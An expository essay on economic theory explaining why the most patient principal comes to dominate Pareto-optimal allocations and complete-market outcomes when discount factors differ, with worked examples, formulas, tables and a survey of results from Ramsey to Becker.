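# How the most patient party comes to dominate efficient long-run plans and markets

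## Several principals, one plan and unequal patience

People, firms and governments differ in how much they care about the future. Since the 1920s economists have studied what happens when such parties share resources over a long period, either by agreement or through trade. A central finding is that the most patient party ends up with nearly everything in the very long run, provided the agreement wastes nothing or the markets are good enough.

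In a simple example, two principals (people, firms or states whose interests a plan serves) jointly own a fund that pays out 100 units of a consumption good every year, for ever. They must agree today on how to divide the good in every future year. It can't be stored, so each year's 100 units must be divided between them that year. The two differ only in patience. A year's delay reduces the value of a unit of utility (the economist's measure of how well off someone is) by one per cent for the first principal and five per cent for the second.

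### Patience as a number

The first principal has a discount factor, β, of 0.99 and the second has one of 0.95. Each gives utility t years ahead β^t times the weight of utility now, so utility ten years ahead has a weight of about 0.90 for the patient principal and 0.60 for the impatient one. The same preferences can be expressed as a yearly discount rate, ρ = −log β, which is about 1.0 per cent for the first principal and 5.1 per cent for the second. A more patient principal has a higher β and a lower ρ.

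Both numbers apply to utility, not to money. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years may well prefer a unit of the good now because an extra unit would matter less to them later, and that preference is not impatience. The discount factor measures only the preference for earlier over later that remains when consumption is the same at both dates.

A gap of four percentage points is small compared with the differences researchers find in real populations. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cite estimates for individuals that range from 0 to 70 per cent a year. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences between people within the same country accounted for 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience. There is little doubt that people differ,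 but such estimates are only rough guides to β because they usually come from choices about money, which also depend on how short of cash people are and whether they trust the promise of later payment.

### Plans that waste nothing

The obvious agreement, splitting the payment equally at 50 units each every year, is wasteful because a trade across years can make both principals better off. Suppose the impatient principal offers to give up two units in year 20 for one extra unit today. Under the equal split, each principal consumes the same amount in both years, so for small trades only the discount factor matters. The impatient principal values a unit in year 20 at 0.95^20, or about 0.36 of a unit today, and would give up as many as 2.8 of them for one unit today. The patient principal values it at about 0.82 and would accept as few as 1.2, so both gain from trading at two.

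A plan is Pareto-optimal when no other feasible plan would help one principal without hurting another. Levin (2006) points out in *General Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, that this standard has essentially nothing to do with fairness, since an allocation in which one person has everything can satisfy it. For example, giving all 100 units to the patient principal every year is Pareto-optimal, and so is giving them all to the other principal.

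The date of judgement matters too. Here the principals judge the plan once, on the day they make it, and are then bound by it. Gollier and Zeckhauser likewise assume that people can commit at date 0. Without commitment the plan may not last. Pakhnin shows that a planner who chose again in a later year, using the two principals' original weights, would pick a different division from the one in the original plan.

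### Why every such plan maximises a weighted sum

There are endlessly many Pareto-optimal plans for the fund, but they have a common form. For each of them one can find two fixed numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, such that the plan makes the following sum as large as possible:

λ₁ Σ β₁^t u₁(c₁(t)) + λ₂ Σ β₂^t u₂(c₂(t)), subject to c₁(t) + c₂(t) = 100 in every year t.

Here c₁(t) is what the first principal consumes in year t, u₁ converts that consumption into utility, and Σ sums over all years from 0 onwards. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ are the welfare weights.

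If each principal's utility function is concave, meaning that every extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, then every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the principals' total discounted utilities. The year-by-year average of any two feasible plans is also feasible, and by concavity it gives each principal at least the average of their total utilities from the two plans. On a graph with the first principal's total discounted utility on one axis and the second's on the other, the region that feasible plans can reach therefore has no dents in its upper-right edge. A Pareto-optimal plan lies on that edge, and through any point on the edge one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights, and no feasible plan has a higher weighted sum than the plan where the line touches. Gollier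 and Zeckhauser give this argument for any number of people, with a plane in place of the line. Conversely, a plan that maximises the sum with positive weights must be Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped one principal and hurt nobody would have raised the sum.

Levin's notes explain the weights using a problem that maximizes the first principal's utility while guaranteeing the second a minimum level. If λ₁ is set to 1, λ₂ is the utility the first principal would gain per unit reduction in that minimum. The weights therefore reflect the terms of a bargain, not merit or patience, and the theory doesn't determine what they should be.

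This argument depends on concavity, but some decisions do not allow averaging. Two towns, for example, either build a dam or they do not. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) handles such cases for several principals who share one agent, which could be a robot, a corporation or a piece of software, by letting the agent choose at random between whole policies at the start. A coin toss between two policies gives each principal an expected utility halfway between those of the two, so randomising makes the set of achievable expected utilities convex. The paper then proves the same characterisation, that the Pareto-optimal policies are the ones that maximise a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. This version does not require utility to be a sum over years, but it does require the principals to judge a lottery by its average utility.

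Each principal's welfare weight λ stays fixed for the whole plan. But the effective weight on a principal's utility in year t is λβ^t, which shrinks faster when the principal's discount factor β is lower.

### Dividing a resource and choosing for everyone

The fund has to be divided, so a unit that goes to one principal is lost to the other. In many other joint decisions, the parties choose a single course of action that affects them all. Pakhnin illustrates the difference with a village. Villagers who graze cattle on a meadow can divide it into plots, and each owner can then use a plot as quickly or as slowly as they prefer, given their patience. They can't divide a fishing ground this way, because fish swim across any boundary. The village has to settle on a single rate of catch, and patient and impatient villagers will disagree about it. Pakhnin puts the climate in the same class as the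 fishing ground.

Pareto-optimal plans maximise a weighted sum in both cases, but the sum has a different shape. If both principals experience the same stream of consumption c(t) and differ only in patience, it becomes

Σ (λ₁β₁^t + λ₂β₂^t) u(c(t)).

The group's consumption isn't divided into shares that could shrink. The patient principal still gains influence over what the group does, because λ₁β₁^t makes up more and more of the bracket over time, and eventually most of it. An impatient villager may end up living under a fishing policy that patient neighbours would have chosen alone, but will still eat as much fish as they do.

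Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if the members of a group differ at all in time preference, every non-dictatorial, Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent, meaning that the group will later want to depart from its own plan. Pakhnin notes that the proof assumes the group applies the same weights to those utilities afresh at every date. A group that instead adjusts the weights as the original plan implies will stay with that plan.

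### Markets in place of an agreement

So far the principals have negotiated. They could also have traded, and for problems of division the outcome has the same form.

In complete markets, people can trade, in advance, claims on every future date and every possible event. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* describes the idealised version. A single market meets once, before the first year, with a price for a unit of the good in each year after each possible history of events. Each person buys and sells within one overall budget, and from then on people only deliver what they have promised, with some enforcement to ensure that they do. Saving, borrowing, insurance and bets are all trades of this sort. The fund carries no risk, so one price per year is enough. If each principal starts out owning half of every payment, the impatient one will sell claims on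 late years and buy claims on early ones, which is the swap that made the equal split look wasteful.

Trade in complete markets ends in a Pareto-optimal allocation, a result known as the first welfare theorem. To see why, suppose some other division of the same goods would make one trader better off and nobody worse off. That trader's new bundle must cost more than what they have, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as what they have. Together, the new bundles would then cost more than all the goods there are, which is impossible because they are made up of those same goods. (With infinitely many years, the argument also requires the total value of what people own to be finite.) Anything true of all Pareto-optimal allocations is therefore true of what complete markets produce, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, rest their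 analysis of long-run market survival on this step.

The theorem assumes that all traders face the same prices, that no trader is big enough to move them, and that everything has a market open to anyone. Levin calls these assumptions heroic. Two principals bargaining directly would hardly take prices as given, so the market version of the example is better read as describing two large groups, one with each discount factor.

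The parties to a negotiated plan can agree on any weights, but in a market initial wealth determines them. QuantEcon's lecture uses a method due to the economist Takashi Negishi, which searches for the weights at which the value of each person's consumption under the plan equals the value of what that person initially owned. These weights are easy to find for the fund if utility is logarithmic, because each trader then spends the fraction 1 − β of current wealth in each period, as Blume and Easley show in a worked example. The patient principal therefore spends 1 per cent of wealth in the first year and the impatient one 5 per cent. Each owns half the fund, so their wealth is equal, and the first payment of 100 units splits into about 17 for the patient principal and 83 for the impatient one. Their welfare weights are in the same ratio of one to five.

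### The claim about the long run

When principals with the same beliefs about the future divide a resource under a Pareto-optimal plan, the most patient principal's share tends to the whole over time, and the consumption of everyone less patient tends to zero. This holds as long as the plan gives every principal a positive weight, however small, and the total to be divided stays within fixed bounds. Economists say that a party vanishes if its consumption tends to zero, survives if it does not, and dominates if its share tends to one. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation of the kind they study, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who vanishes and who survives. The initial bargain does not affect who survives, and neither does the size of the gap in patience, so a principal with a discount factor (β) of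 0.990 eventually vanishes if another has one of 0.991. By the first welfare theorem, the same holds for complete markets, where the result is close to a conjecture that Frank Ramsey made in 1928 about who ends up owning capital.

The claim concerns only shares at late dates, so the impatient principal need not do badly out of the plan as a whole. In the market version, it could have kept half of every payment but chose to trade, so by its own preferences on the first day it is better off than under the equal split. It gets 83 units immediately, and most of what it gives up comes in years to which it attaches little weight. At β = 0.95, utility in year 200 has less than one 28,000th of the weight of utility today.

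Gollier and Zeckhauser treat larger early shares for the impatient as plainly efficient. Pakhnin finds the same result troubling enough to doubt whether Pareto optimality is a suitable standard when patience differs, since read literally it lets everyone but the most patient "starve to death". The larger early shares are less reassuring when the principal is a state or a family, because the people who go short late in the plan are not the people who agreed to it.

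## How the effective weight moves to the most patient principal

Write P for the patient principal in the example of the fund and I for the impatient one. Because nobody can store the good, a choice made for one year leaves the other years untouched, and the weighted sum that a Pareto-optimal plan maximises breaks up into a separate problem for each year. In year t the plan splits 100 units so as to maximise

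λ_P β_P^t u_P(c_P) + λ_I β_I^t u_I(c_I).

Only the effective weights, λ_P β_P^t and λ_I β_I^t, change from one year to the next.

### From weights to consumption

Suppose the plan shifts a very small amount of the good from I to P in year t. P's term in the sum rises by λ_P β_P^t u_P′(c_P) per unit shifted, where u′ is marginal utility, the utility that a little more consumption adds. I's term falls by λ_I β_I^t u_I′(c_I). If the gain and the loss differed, a small shift in one direction or the other would increase the sum. At the best split they must therefore be equal, as long as both principals consume something. Rearranging this first-order condition gives

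u_I′(c_I) / u_P′(c_P) = (λ_P/λ_I) (β_P/β_I)^t.

The right-hand side grows without limit because β_P is larger than β_I, so the left-hand side must too. Its denominator, P's marginal utility, never falls below u_P′(100) because P never receives more than 100 units. The numerator, I's marginal utility, must therefore grow without limit, which for a concave utility function happens only as consumption approaches zero. So I's consumption vanishes, and P, who receives the rest, dominates. Blume and Easley use the same steps for any number of traders in an uncertain world, where differing beliefs also enter the ratio. They warn that the step involving the denominator may fail if total resources grow too quickly.

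A low welfare weight on the patient principal delays this outcome but can't prevent it, because λ_P/λ_I is a constant multiplying a term that keeps growing. Even if the patient principal's welfare weight were a thousandth of the impatient principal's, its effective weight would catch up after about 167 years.

### How fast the shares move

For discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the ratio of effective weights grows by 4.2 per cent a year and doubles about every 17 years. How quickly consumption follows depends on how much the principals mind uneven consumption. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, γ: when consumption rises by one per cent, marginal utility falls by about γ per cent. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. If both principals have the same constant γ, marginal utility is proportional to c^(−γ), and the first-order condition becomes

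c_P / c_I = [(λ_P/λ_I) (β_P/β_I)^t]^(1/γ).

Hara (2019), in *Heterogeneous Impatience of Individual Consumers and Decreasing Impatience of the Representative Consumer*, raises the effective weights to the same power 1/γ in an economy with any number of consumers. Under logarithmic utility the consumption ratio simply equals the ratio of effective weights. With γ = 2 it equals the square root of that ratio, so every stage takes twice as long when the welfare weights are equal. Solving for time shows when the patient principal's share reaches a given level s:

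t = [γ log(s/(1 − s)) + log(λ_I/λ_P)] / (ρ_I − ρ_P).

The table gives the patient principal's percentage share of the fund. The last column uses the welfare weights that correspond to equal wealth.

| Year | Equal weights, γ = 1 | Equal weights, γ = 2 | Equal wealth, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 73.7 | 62.6 | 35.9 |
| 50 | 88.7 | 73.7 | 61.1 |
| 100 | 98.4 | 88.7 | 92.5 |
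| 200 | 99.97 | 98.4 | 99.9 |

These are long times for a household but not for a state, a university endowment or a family trust. Halving the gap in discount rates doubles the wait, because the gap is in the denominator of the formula. With discount factors of 0.991 and 0.990, equal weights and logarithmic utility, the ratio of effective weights takes almost 690 years to double, and the more patient principal needs about 4,550 years to reach 99 per cent of the weight. The limit is unchanged, but no actual agreement would last long enough to come near it.

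Gollier and Zeckhauser describe the pace in a way that doesn't require a shared γ. They define a person's tolerance for consumption fluctuations as T = −u′/u″, which is large when marginal utility changes little as consumption changes. For two principals dividing a constant total, their result implies that the patient one's consumption rises each year by approximately

(ρ_I − ρ_P) × T_P T_I / (T_P + T_I).

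Under logarithmic utility, each principal's tolerance for fluctuations, T, equals its consumption. The patient principal therefore gains about one unit a year when the 100 units are split evenly, but less than 0.4 once it has 90 of them. If either principal had almost no tolerance for fluctuations, the product of the two tolerances would be close to zero and the shares would hardly change, however large the gap in patience.

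### More than two principals

With many principals, the same condition holds for every pair. Under logarithmic utility, principal i's share in year t is its effective weight divided by the sum of everyone's, λ_i β_i^t / Σ_j λ_j β_j^t. If the number of principals is finite, the effective weight of the one with the largest β eventually exceeds that of all the others combined.

Principals of intermediate patience can gain for a long time before they lose out. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that, when the total is constant, a person's consumption rises as long as their discount rate is below the group's average rate, weighted by each member's tolerance. Suppose a third principal with a discount factor of 0.97 joins the fund, and all three have logarithmic utility and equal wealth. The third principal starts with a third of the fund, and its share climbs to about 40 per cent around year 40, because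 the least patient principal gives up consumption faster than the most patient one can take it all. After that, the average rate drops below the third principal's rate, and its share falls to 27 per cent in year 100 and 5 per cent in year 200.

If two principals share the highest discount factor, the factor (β_1/β_2)^t equals 1 in every year and the ratio of their effective weights stays at λ_1/λ_2. Together they end up with all the effective weight, and they divide it according to the welfare weights set in the original bargain. Only in such a tie do the welfare weights still matter in the very long run.

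### Equal weights and equal wealth

Setting equal weights, λ_P = λ_I, favours the patient principal, because each weight multiplies a total of discounted utility and patience makes that total larger. One unit of utility every year for ever adds up to 1/(1 − β), which is 100 for the patient principal and 20 for the impatient one.

With equal wealth and logarithmic utility, the welfare weights are instead proportional to 1 − β, so the patient principal starts with one-fifth of the other's weight. The ratio of the patient principal's effective weight to the other's takes about 39 years to grow fivefold. The two effective weights are therefore equal at about year 39, and the ratio reaches each later level about 39 years later than it would with equal welfare weights.

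The link between wealth and weights is this simple only for logarithmic utility. Hara remarks that welfare weights are generally hard to relate to wealth, which can make it hard to apply results stated in terms of weights. In a negotiation, this means that someone who proposes equal weights has not yet shown the parties what they would receive.

### Why the impatient principal agrees

The natural way to judge a plan is to compare it with what each principal could have had without it, which here is 50 units a year forever. The next table compares this equal split with two Pareto-optimal plans, assuming logarithmic utility. It gives each principal's total discounted utility and, in brackets, the constant yearly consumption that would provide the same utility.

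| Plan | Patient principal | Impatient principal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split every year | 391.2 (50.0 units) | 78.2 (50.0 units) |
| Optimal plan, equal wealth | 409.2 (59.9 units) | 83.4 (64.9 units) |
| Optimal plan, equal welfare weights | 444.5 (85.2 units) | 67.8 (29.7 units) |

The equal-wealth plan is worth as much as a permanent rise of 30 per cent to the impatient principal and 20 per cent to the patient one. The impatient principal gains more, even though its effective weight vanishes over time.

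The impatient principal receives more than half of each payment from year 0 through year 39. Those forty payments carry 87 per cent of the total weight it gives to all years, but only 33 per cent of the patient principal's.

The plan with equal welfare weights is Pareto-optimal, but it fails the same test. It gives the impatient principal 50 units in the first year and less in every later year, so that principal would do better to keep its half of the fund. An impatient principal with an alternative should therefore ask for a larger welfare weight before it signs, and a plan that both sides accept freely will normally favour the impatient principal for a long opening period.

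The impatient principal agrees to the plan in year 0, but by year 60 it would gladly exchange the rest of the plan for a new equal split. It has already had its best years and now receives about 30 units, with less to come. Discounting can't remove this motive, because in year 60 the principal gives that year full weight.

### Switching on a single date

The shares slide gradually because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With linear utility, where every unit is worth the same, nothing holds the plan back from an extreme split. It gives all 100 units to whichever principal has the larger effective weight that year. Control passes from the impatient principal to the patient one after

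t* = log(λ_I/λ_P) / log(β_P/β_I),

and it never passes back. If λ_I is no larger than λ_P, the patient principal has control from the beginning, apart from a tie in year 0 when the weights are equal. This is also the date on which two principals with a common γ would have equal shares. Concavity turns a jump at t* into a long transition around it.

The linear case makes the bargain easy to see. If both principals own half of the fund and trade in complete markets, the impatient one takes the first 35 payments in full and the patient one takes all the rest. In discounted units, the impatient principal's total rises from 1,000 under the equal split to about 1,668, and the patient principal's from 5,000 to about 7,034. (The switch comes a few years before year 39 because the weights that correspond to equal wealth are different under linear utility.)

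A similar switch occurs when principals share a single yearly decision with two options, such as which of two sites a shared research vessel should work at. Let g_P be the extra utility that P gets in a year from its preferred option, and g_I the extra utility that I gets from the other one. The plan chooses P's option once λ_P β_P^t g_P exceeds λ_I β_I^t g_I, so

t* = log(λ_I g_I / (λ_P g_P)) / log(β_P/β_I).

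A principal with a lot at stake in the decision can therefore keep control longer, but only by a fixed number of years.

If the group has a finer range of options, it may move through compromises instead. When two principals with equal welfare weights and the same utility function share one stream of consumption, as in a common fishery, the group discounts the future at the weighted average of their two rates. That average falls smoothly, from about 3.1 per cent at first to 1.5 per cent after 50 years and 1.1 per cent after 100. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) objects that Jackson and Yariv's theorem leaves out the main instruments for settling conflicts over time, because it assumes both one common stream and fixed weights.

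Pairs of people do find the switching plan when they have a reason to. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had 204 participants at Princeton play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, the players could coordinate on which of them got 6 points and which got 1. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The experimenters simulated patience by giving each player a 30, 40 or 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round, which has the same effect on expected earnings as a discount factor of that size. Players could chat before each game but not during it.

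For a discount factor of 0.9 against one of 0.3, the plan with the highest total of normalised payoffs, which amounts to welfare weights of 1 − β, pays the impatient player first. The patient player should get the higher payoff from the first round t in which

(1 − β_P) β_P^(t−1) > (1 − β_I) β_I^(t−1).

In round 2 the patient player's side is 0.09 and the impatient player's is 0.21, and in round 3 they are 0.081 and 0.063. The impatient player should therefore have the first two rounds and the patient player every later one. In nearly all games the impatient player got the higher payoff for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player got it from then on. When the discount factors were 0.4 and 0.3, the less patient player usually went first, but alternating was still the most common pattern and only a minority of pairs made the full trade.

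That group still made up a substantial fraction of the pairs. Even a small gap in patience reduced coordination failures, because it determined who should go first.

The experiment is good evidence that people can discover such a trade and carry it out without a contract, but weaker evidence about plans that run for decades. The impatient players had nothing to gain by breaking the deal, since a player who refused to go along lost the one point that coordination still paid. In other settings, players may gain by breaking it. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, proved that two players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs across time. They also proved that many of these trades cannot survive without outside enforcement, however patient the players are, even when the trades leave both players better off than they could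 make themselves alone. A principal that has already received most of its benefits may leave because it has too little to gain from the rest of the plan.

### Cut-off at a finite date

Under logarithmic utility the impatient principal's consumption becomes tiny but never reaches zero, because the first crumb of consumption has unlimited marginal utility. Many plausible utility functions lack this property. If u_I′(0) is finite, there comes a year in which even the first unit is worth more to the plan in the patient principal's hands, and from then on the impatient one gets nothing at all. The cut-off comes at

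t = log[λ_I u_I′(0) / (λ_P u_P′(100))] / (ρ_I − ρ_P).

Linear utility is the special case in which u_I′(0) and u_P′(100) are equal and the formula reduces to the one for t*.

With exponential utility, u(c) = −e^(−ac), and a = 0.02 for both principals, relative risk aversion is 1 at a consumption of 50 units. The first-order condition now fixes the difference between the two consumption levels instead of their ratio. With equal welfare weights, the patient principal's consumption rises by about one unit a year and the impatient principal's falls by the same amount. In year 48 the impatient principal receives half a unit, and from year 49 onwards it receives nothing. Under logarithmic utility with the same weights, it would still receive nearly 12 units in year 49.

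Without a rule against negative consumption, the first-order condition would keep lowering the impatient principal's consumption by one unit a year even after it reached zero. *Exponential Utility with Non-Negative Consumption* (2011) adds that rule and works out the equilibrium in complete markets for traders who differ from one another.

### Plans that end

The yearly first-order condition does not depend on when the plan ends. For given welfare weights, a plan that stops after 20 payments therefore divides each of them exactly as an endless plan would, but it stops before much of the effective weight has moved to the patient principal.

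A finite horizon does change the weights that correspond to equal wealth, because an impatient principal with only 20 years to provide for has fewer later payments to sell. Under logarithmic utility, the weights become proportional to (1 − β)/(1 − β^N), where N is the number of payments. With 20 payments, the patient principal gets 41 per cent of the first payment, compared with 17 per cent when the fund lasts for ever. Its share rises to 61 per cent by the last payment, which leaves 39 per cent for the impatient principal.

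A short horizon also leaves less to gain from trade. Fujishige and Chen (2013) showed that in two-player repeated games with unequal discounting, the set of achievable payoffs expands as the horizon lengthens, except in special cases. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) numerically computed optimal finite plans for several households that also own capital. It found that, as in simpler plans, the more patient a household was, the more of its consumption came towards the end. The pattern was less clear in a variant that ruled out default, where initial capital seemed to matter as well as patience.

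### A principal who does not discount at all

The closer the patient principal's discount factor is to 1, the longer it agrees to wait before its effective weight matches the impatient principal's. When the two have equal wealth and logarithmic utility, and the impatient principal's discount factor is 0.95, the wait is 39 years if the patient principal's discount factor is 0.99, 78 years if it is 0.999 and 121 years if it is 0.9999. A best plan exists in each case, but the wait has no upper limit as the patient principal's discount factor approaches 1.

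The weighted sum breaks down at β = 1 because undiscounted utility summed over endless years is usually infinite. One alternative is to judge a stream of consumption only by its long-run level. In *Lack of Pareto Optimal Allocations in Economies with Infinitely Many Commodities*, Araujo (1985) proved that with such preferences there may be no Pareto-optimal allocation that everyone would accept in place of what they already own.

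*Beyond the Horizon* (Eveson and Thijssen, 2013) presents an example of Araujo's that applies directly to the fund. One principal has linear utility and a discount factor of 1/2. The other, the long-run principal, cares only about the lowest level to which its consumption keeps returning, however far ahead one looks. Each owns half of every payment. Suppose the discounting principal takes everything until some year T and the long-run principal takes everything afterwards. The long-run principal then has its best possible outcome, a long-run level of 100. Postponing the handover by a year doesn't lower that level, and it gives the discounting principal another 100 units. The same is true of every further postponement, so no handover date is best. But if the handover never comes, the long-run principal gets nothing.

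The same difficulty arises in plans without a handover date. Any plan that gives the long-run principal a positive long-run level must give it something in some years, and moving one of those years' consumption to the discounting principal would harm no one. The only Pareto-optimal plan therefore gives everything to the discounting principal for ever. The long-run principal would refuse this plan because it can have 50 units a year by keeping its own half.

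Boyd (1989), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, constructs a similar failure with just two goods and argues that endless time is not the underlying cause. One person needs some of the first good, however little, to enjoy the second. The other person values both. Transferring half of the first person's holding of the first good always helps the other person without hurting the first, but transferring all of it leaves the first person unable to enjoy the second good. In both examples, a series of harmless steps leads to a harmful limit. Discounting prevents this over time because it makes sufficiently distant changes negligible. Araujo's general theorem shows that a continuity requirement on preferences guarantees acceptable Pareto-optimal allocations if and only if it also forces people to be impatient.

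A principal might also discount single years in the ordinary way and place some separate weight on the indefinite future. Eveson and Thijssen (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Existence of Quasi-Equilibrium in Exchange Economies*, studied such consumers, assuming finite marginal utility at zero. They found that every point on the Pareto frontier is attainable only if, for each pair of consumers, the ratio of their weights on distant years approaches the ratio of their weights on the indefinite future. Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 can't meet this condition, because (0.99/0.95)^t grows without limit while the ratio of the weights on the indefinite future is fixed. The plan would give everything to the patient principal in distant single years, but it may call for sharing in the indefinite future. When it does, any plan can be improved by starting the sharing a little later. If the condition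 fails, any market equilibrium of the kind they study leaves at least one consumer with nothing in the indefinite future.

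## How saving and lending hand capital to the most patient

The two principals can reach the same division without signing a long-term plan. Suppose each owns half of the fund's shares. Every year they receive their part of the 100 units and then trade shares at the price that makes purchases equal sales. The impatient principal keeps selling a few shares to pay for extra consumption, and the patient one keeps buying them.

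### Spending a fixed fraction of wealth

A household with logarithmic utility spends the fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year because it divides its money between years to maximize total discounted utility. Let p(t) be today's price of a unit of the good delivered in year t. An extra unit of money spent on year t buys 1/p(t) units of the good, each of which adds β^t/c(t) to total discounted utility. At the best division, an extra unit of money adds the same utility in every year, so β^t/(p(t)c(t)) is the same for all t. Spending on year t, p(t)c(t), is therefore proportional to β^t. Since 1 + β + β² + … equals 1/(1 − β), current consumption takes the fraction 1 − β of wealth and leaves the fraction β for later years.

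The interest rate does not appear in this rule because, with logarithmic utility, its two effects on spending cancel. A higher rate makes saving more rewarding, which is a reason to spend less today, but it also makes a saver richer, which is a reason to spend more.

Both principals earn the same return on what they keep, so only the fraction they keep affects their shares of total wealth. If s_i(t) is the share of principal i in year t, then

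s_i(t+1) = β_i s_i(t) / Σ_j β_j s_j(t).

Each year, trade multiplies each principal's share of wealth by that principal's discount factor, and dividing by the total keeps the shares summing to one. The ratio of the patient principal's wealth to the impatient one's therefore grows by a factor of β_P/β_I a year, just as the ratio of their effective weights does in a Pareto-optimal plan.

This happens even when traders know very little. Beaumont, Culham and Kercheval (2013), in *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models with Heterogeneous Agents*, study any number of agents who trade one stock with a random dividend. None of them knows how wealthy or patient the others are, so each has to guess how future share prices will depend on the dividend. Under logarithmic utility, these guesses don't affect how many shares an agent wants. Holdings follow the recursion above whether the guesses are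 right or wrong, and whatever the dividends turn out to be. The most patient agents end up with all the stock, even though no one can take short positions. The proof relies on logarithmic utility. The agents in the model also have no income except dividends, and adding wages changes the result considerably.

### The interest rate

Write R for the gross interest rate, the number of units a saver gets next year for each unit saved today. Principal i's wealth next year is β_i R times its wealth this year, and since it always spends the same fraction, its consumption changes by the same factor. Total consumption is 100 in both years, so R Σ β_i c_i(t) = 100, which gives

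1/R = Σ β_i c_i(t) / 100.

The gross interest rate R is thus one over the average of the principals' discount factors, weighted by their shares of consumption. It lies between 1/β_P and 1/β_I while both principals consume. As the patient principal's share of consumption tends to one, R tends to 1/β_P.

The table follows the fund through three dates, starting from equal wealth.

| | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Limit |
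|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate until next year (%) | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Price of the whole fund after the payment | 3,233 | 6,790 | 9,301 | 9,900 |
| Payment the impatient principal receives | 50.0 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Its consumption | 83.3 | 38.9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Value of the shares it sells | 33.3 | 27.6 | 5.9 | 0 |

In year 0 the impatient principal receives 50 units and consumes 83, making up the difference by selling about 1 per cent of the fund. By year 50 it owns a ninth of the fund, so it receives 11 units but still consumes 39. In year 100 it owns 1.6 per cent and gets most of its consumption from selling what remains.

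The price of the fund almost triples over the century, although the yearly payment never changes, because patient owners value distant payments more and hold a growing share of the wealth. The impatient principal benefits at first because it sells its shares at rising prices, and its wealth falls by only 0.7 per cent in the first year. By year 100 the price has little further to rise, and the principal's wealth is falling by 3.7 per cent a year.

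The same logic applies to other concave utility functions. A household that can freely save and borrow chooses rising consumption when β_i R is above 1 and falling consumption when it is below 1. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, describes what would happen if the interest rate never changed. Households with a discount rate above the interest rate would eventually lose everything, and those with a lower discount rate would grow rich without limit. In a whole economy, however, the patient households' saving adds to the capital stock, and extra capital earns less and less. The interest rate therefore falls towards the discount rate of the most patient household, so all less patient households end up with discount rates above the interest rate and lose their wealth.

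### Ramsey's two classes

The idea goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. Most of the article is about how much of its income a nation should save, but in the last two pages Ramsey asks what determines the interest rate when people discount the future at different rates, and gives two answers.

In one version, people don't care about their heirs. They start working life with no capital, and they end it with none because they spend their savings on an annuity. When young, people with a discount rate below the interest rate save, and people with a discount rate above it borrow. Patient and impatient people coexist indefinitely because each new generation starts with no capital.

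In the other version families live for ever, or act as if they did. Ramsey assumes that a finite income x₁ is enough for "bliss", the greatest utility anyone could have, and that nobody can live on less than x₂. At an interest rate r, a family with a discount rate below r goes on raising its consumption until it reaches bliss. A family with a discount rate above r goes on reducing its consumption, first by using up its capital and then by borrowing, until the interest on its debts leaves it just enough to live on. If m(r) of the n families are more patient than the interest rate, total income must satisfy

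f(c) = m(r) x₁ + (n − m(r)) x₂, with r = f′(c).

Here c is the country's capital, f(c) is the income it produces, and f′(c) is the income from one more unit of capital. These two equations generally have a single solution. Society then consists of two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Economists now use the name "Ramsey's conjecture" for a stronger claim, that in the long run the most patient households own all the capital. In Ramsey's own version, the thrifty families can have quite different discount rates. They stop saving once they reach bliss, so the interest rate r can stay above all their discount rates. Later models usually have no bliss point, so any household with a discount rate below r keeps accumulating, and the economy can settle only when r equals the lowest discount rate. The only households that still own capital at that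 point are those with a discount rate exactly equal to r, a group Ramsey had put aside in a footnote as a "negligible number" of families.

Ramsey described a state in which every family's consumption stays constant, but he did not prove that an economy would reach it.

### Capital without borrowing

Becker (1980) proved the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In the model, firms use capital and labour to produce a good that people can either consume or use as capital. Households earn wages and a return on any capital they own. Their capital can be zero but not negative, so they cannot borrow against future wages.

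Becker found only one stationary equilibrium, a state in which capital, prices and everyone's consumption stay constant. In it, the most patient household owns the whole capital stock. A household that owns capital could save a little more or a little less, so it keeps its consumption constant only if β_i R = 1. A household without capital can't save any less, so its consumption can stay constant as long as β_i R is no greater than 1. If R were above 1/β for the most patient household, that household would save more and its consumption would rise, and if R were lower, nobody would want to hold capital. R must therefore equal one over the highest discount factor, and no other household wants to own capital at that rate.

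Suppose two households with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 live in an economy that produces 100 units a year after replacing worn-out capital. Wages make up 70 of these units and are split equally, and the return on capital makes up the other 30. In Becker's stationary equilibrium, the impatient household has lost all its capital and consumes only its wage of 35 units a year, while the patient household consumes the other 65. The impatient household would consume the same amount if its discount factor were 0.98 or 0.50.

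Like the equal split of the fund, this outcome is not Pareto-optimal. A small loan at 3 per cent would make both households better off, but the ban on borrowing prevents it. The outcome also depends on the same set of households remaining in the economy for ever. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin show that less patient households can retain some capital if new households keep arriving with none.

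### Borrowing against future wages

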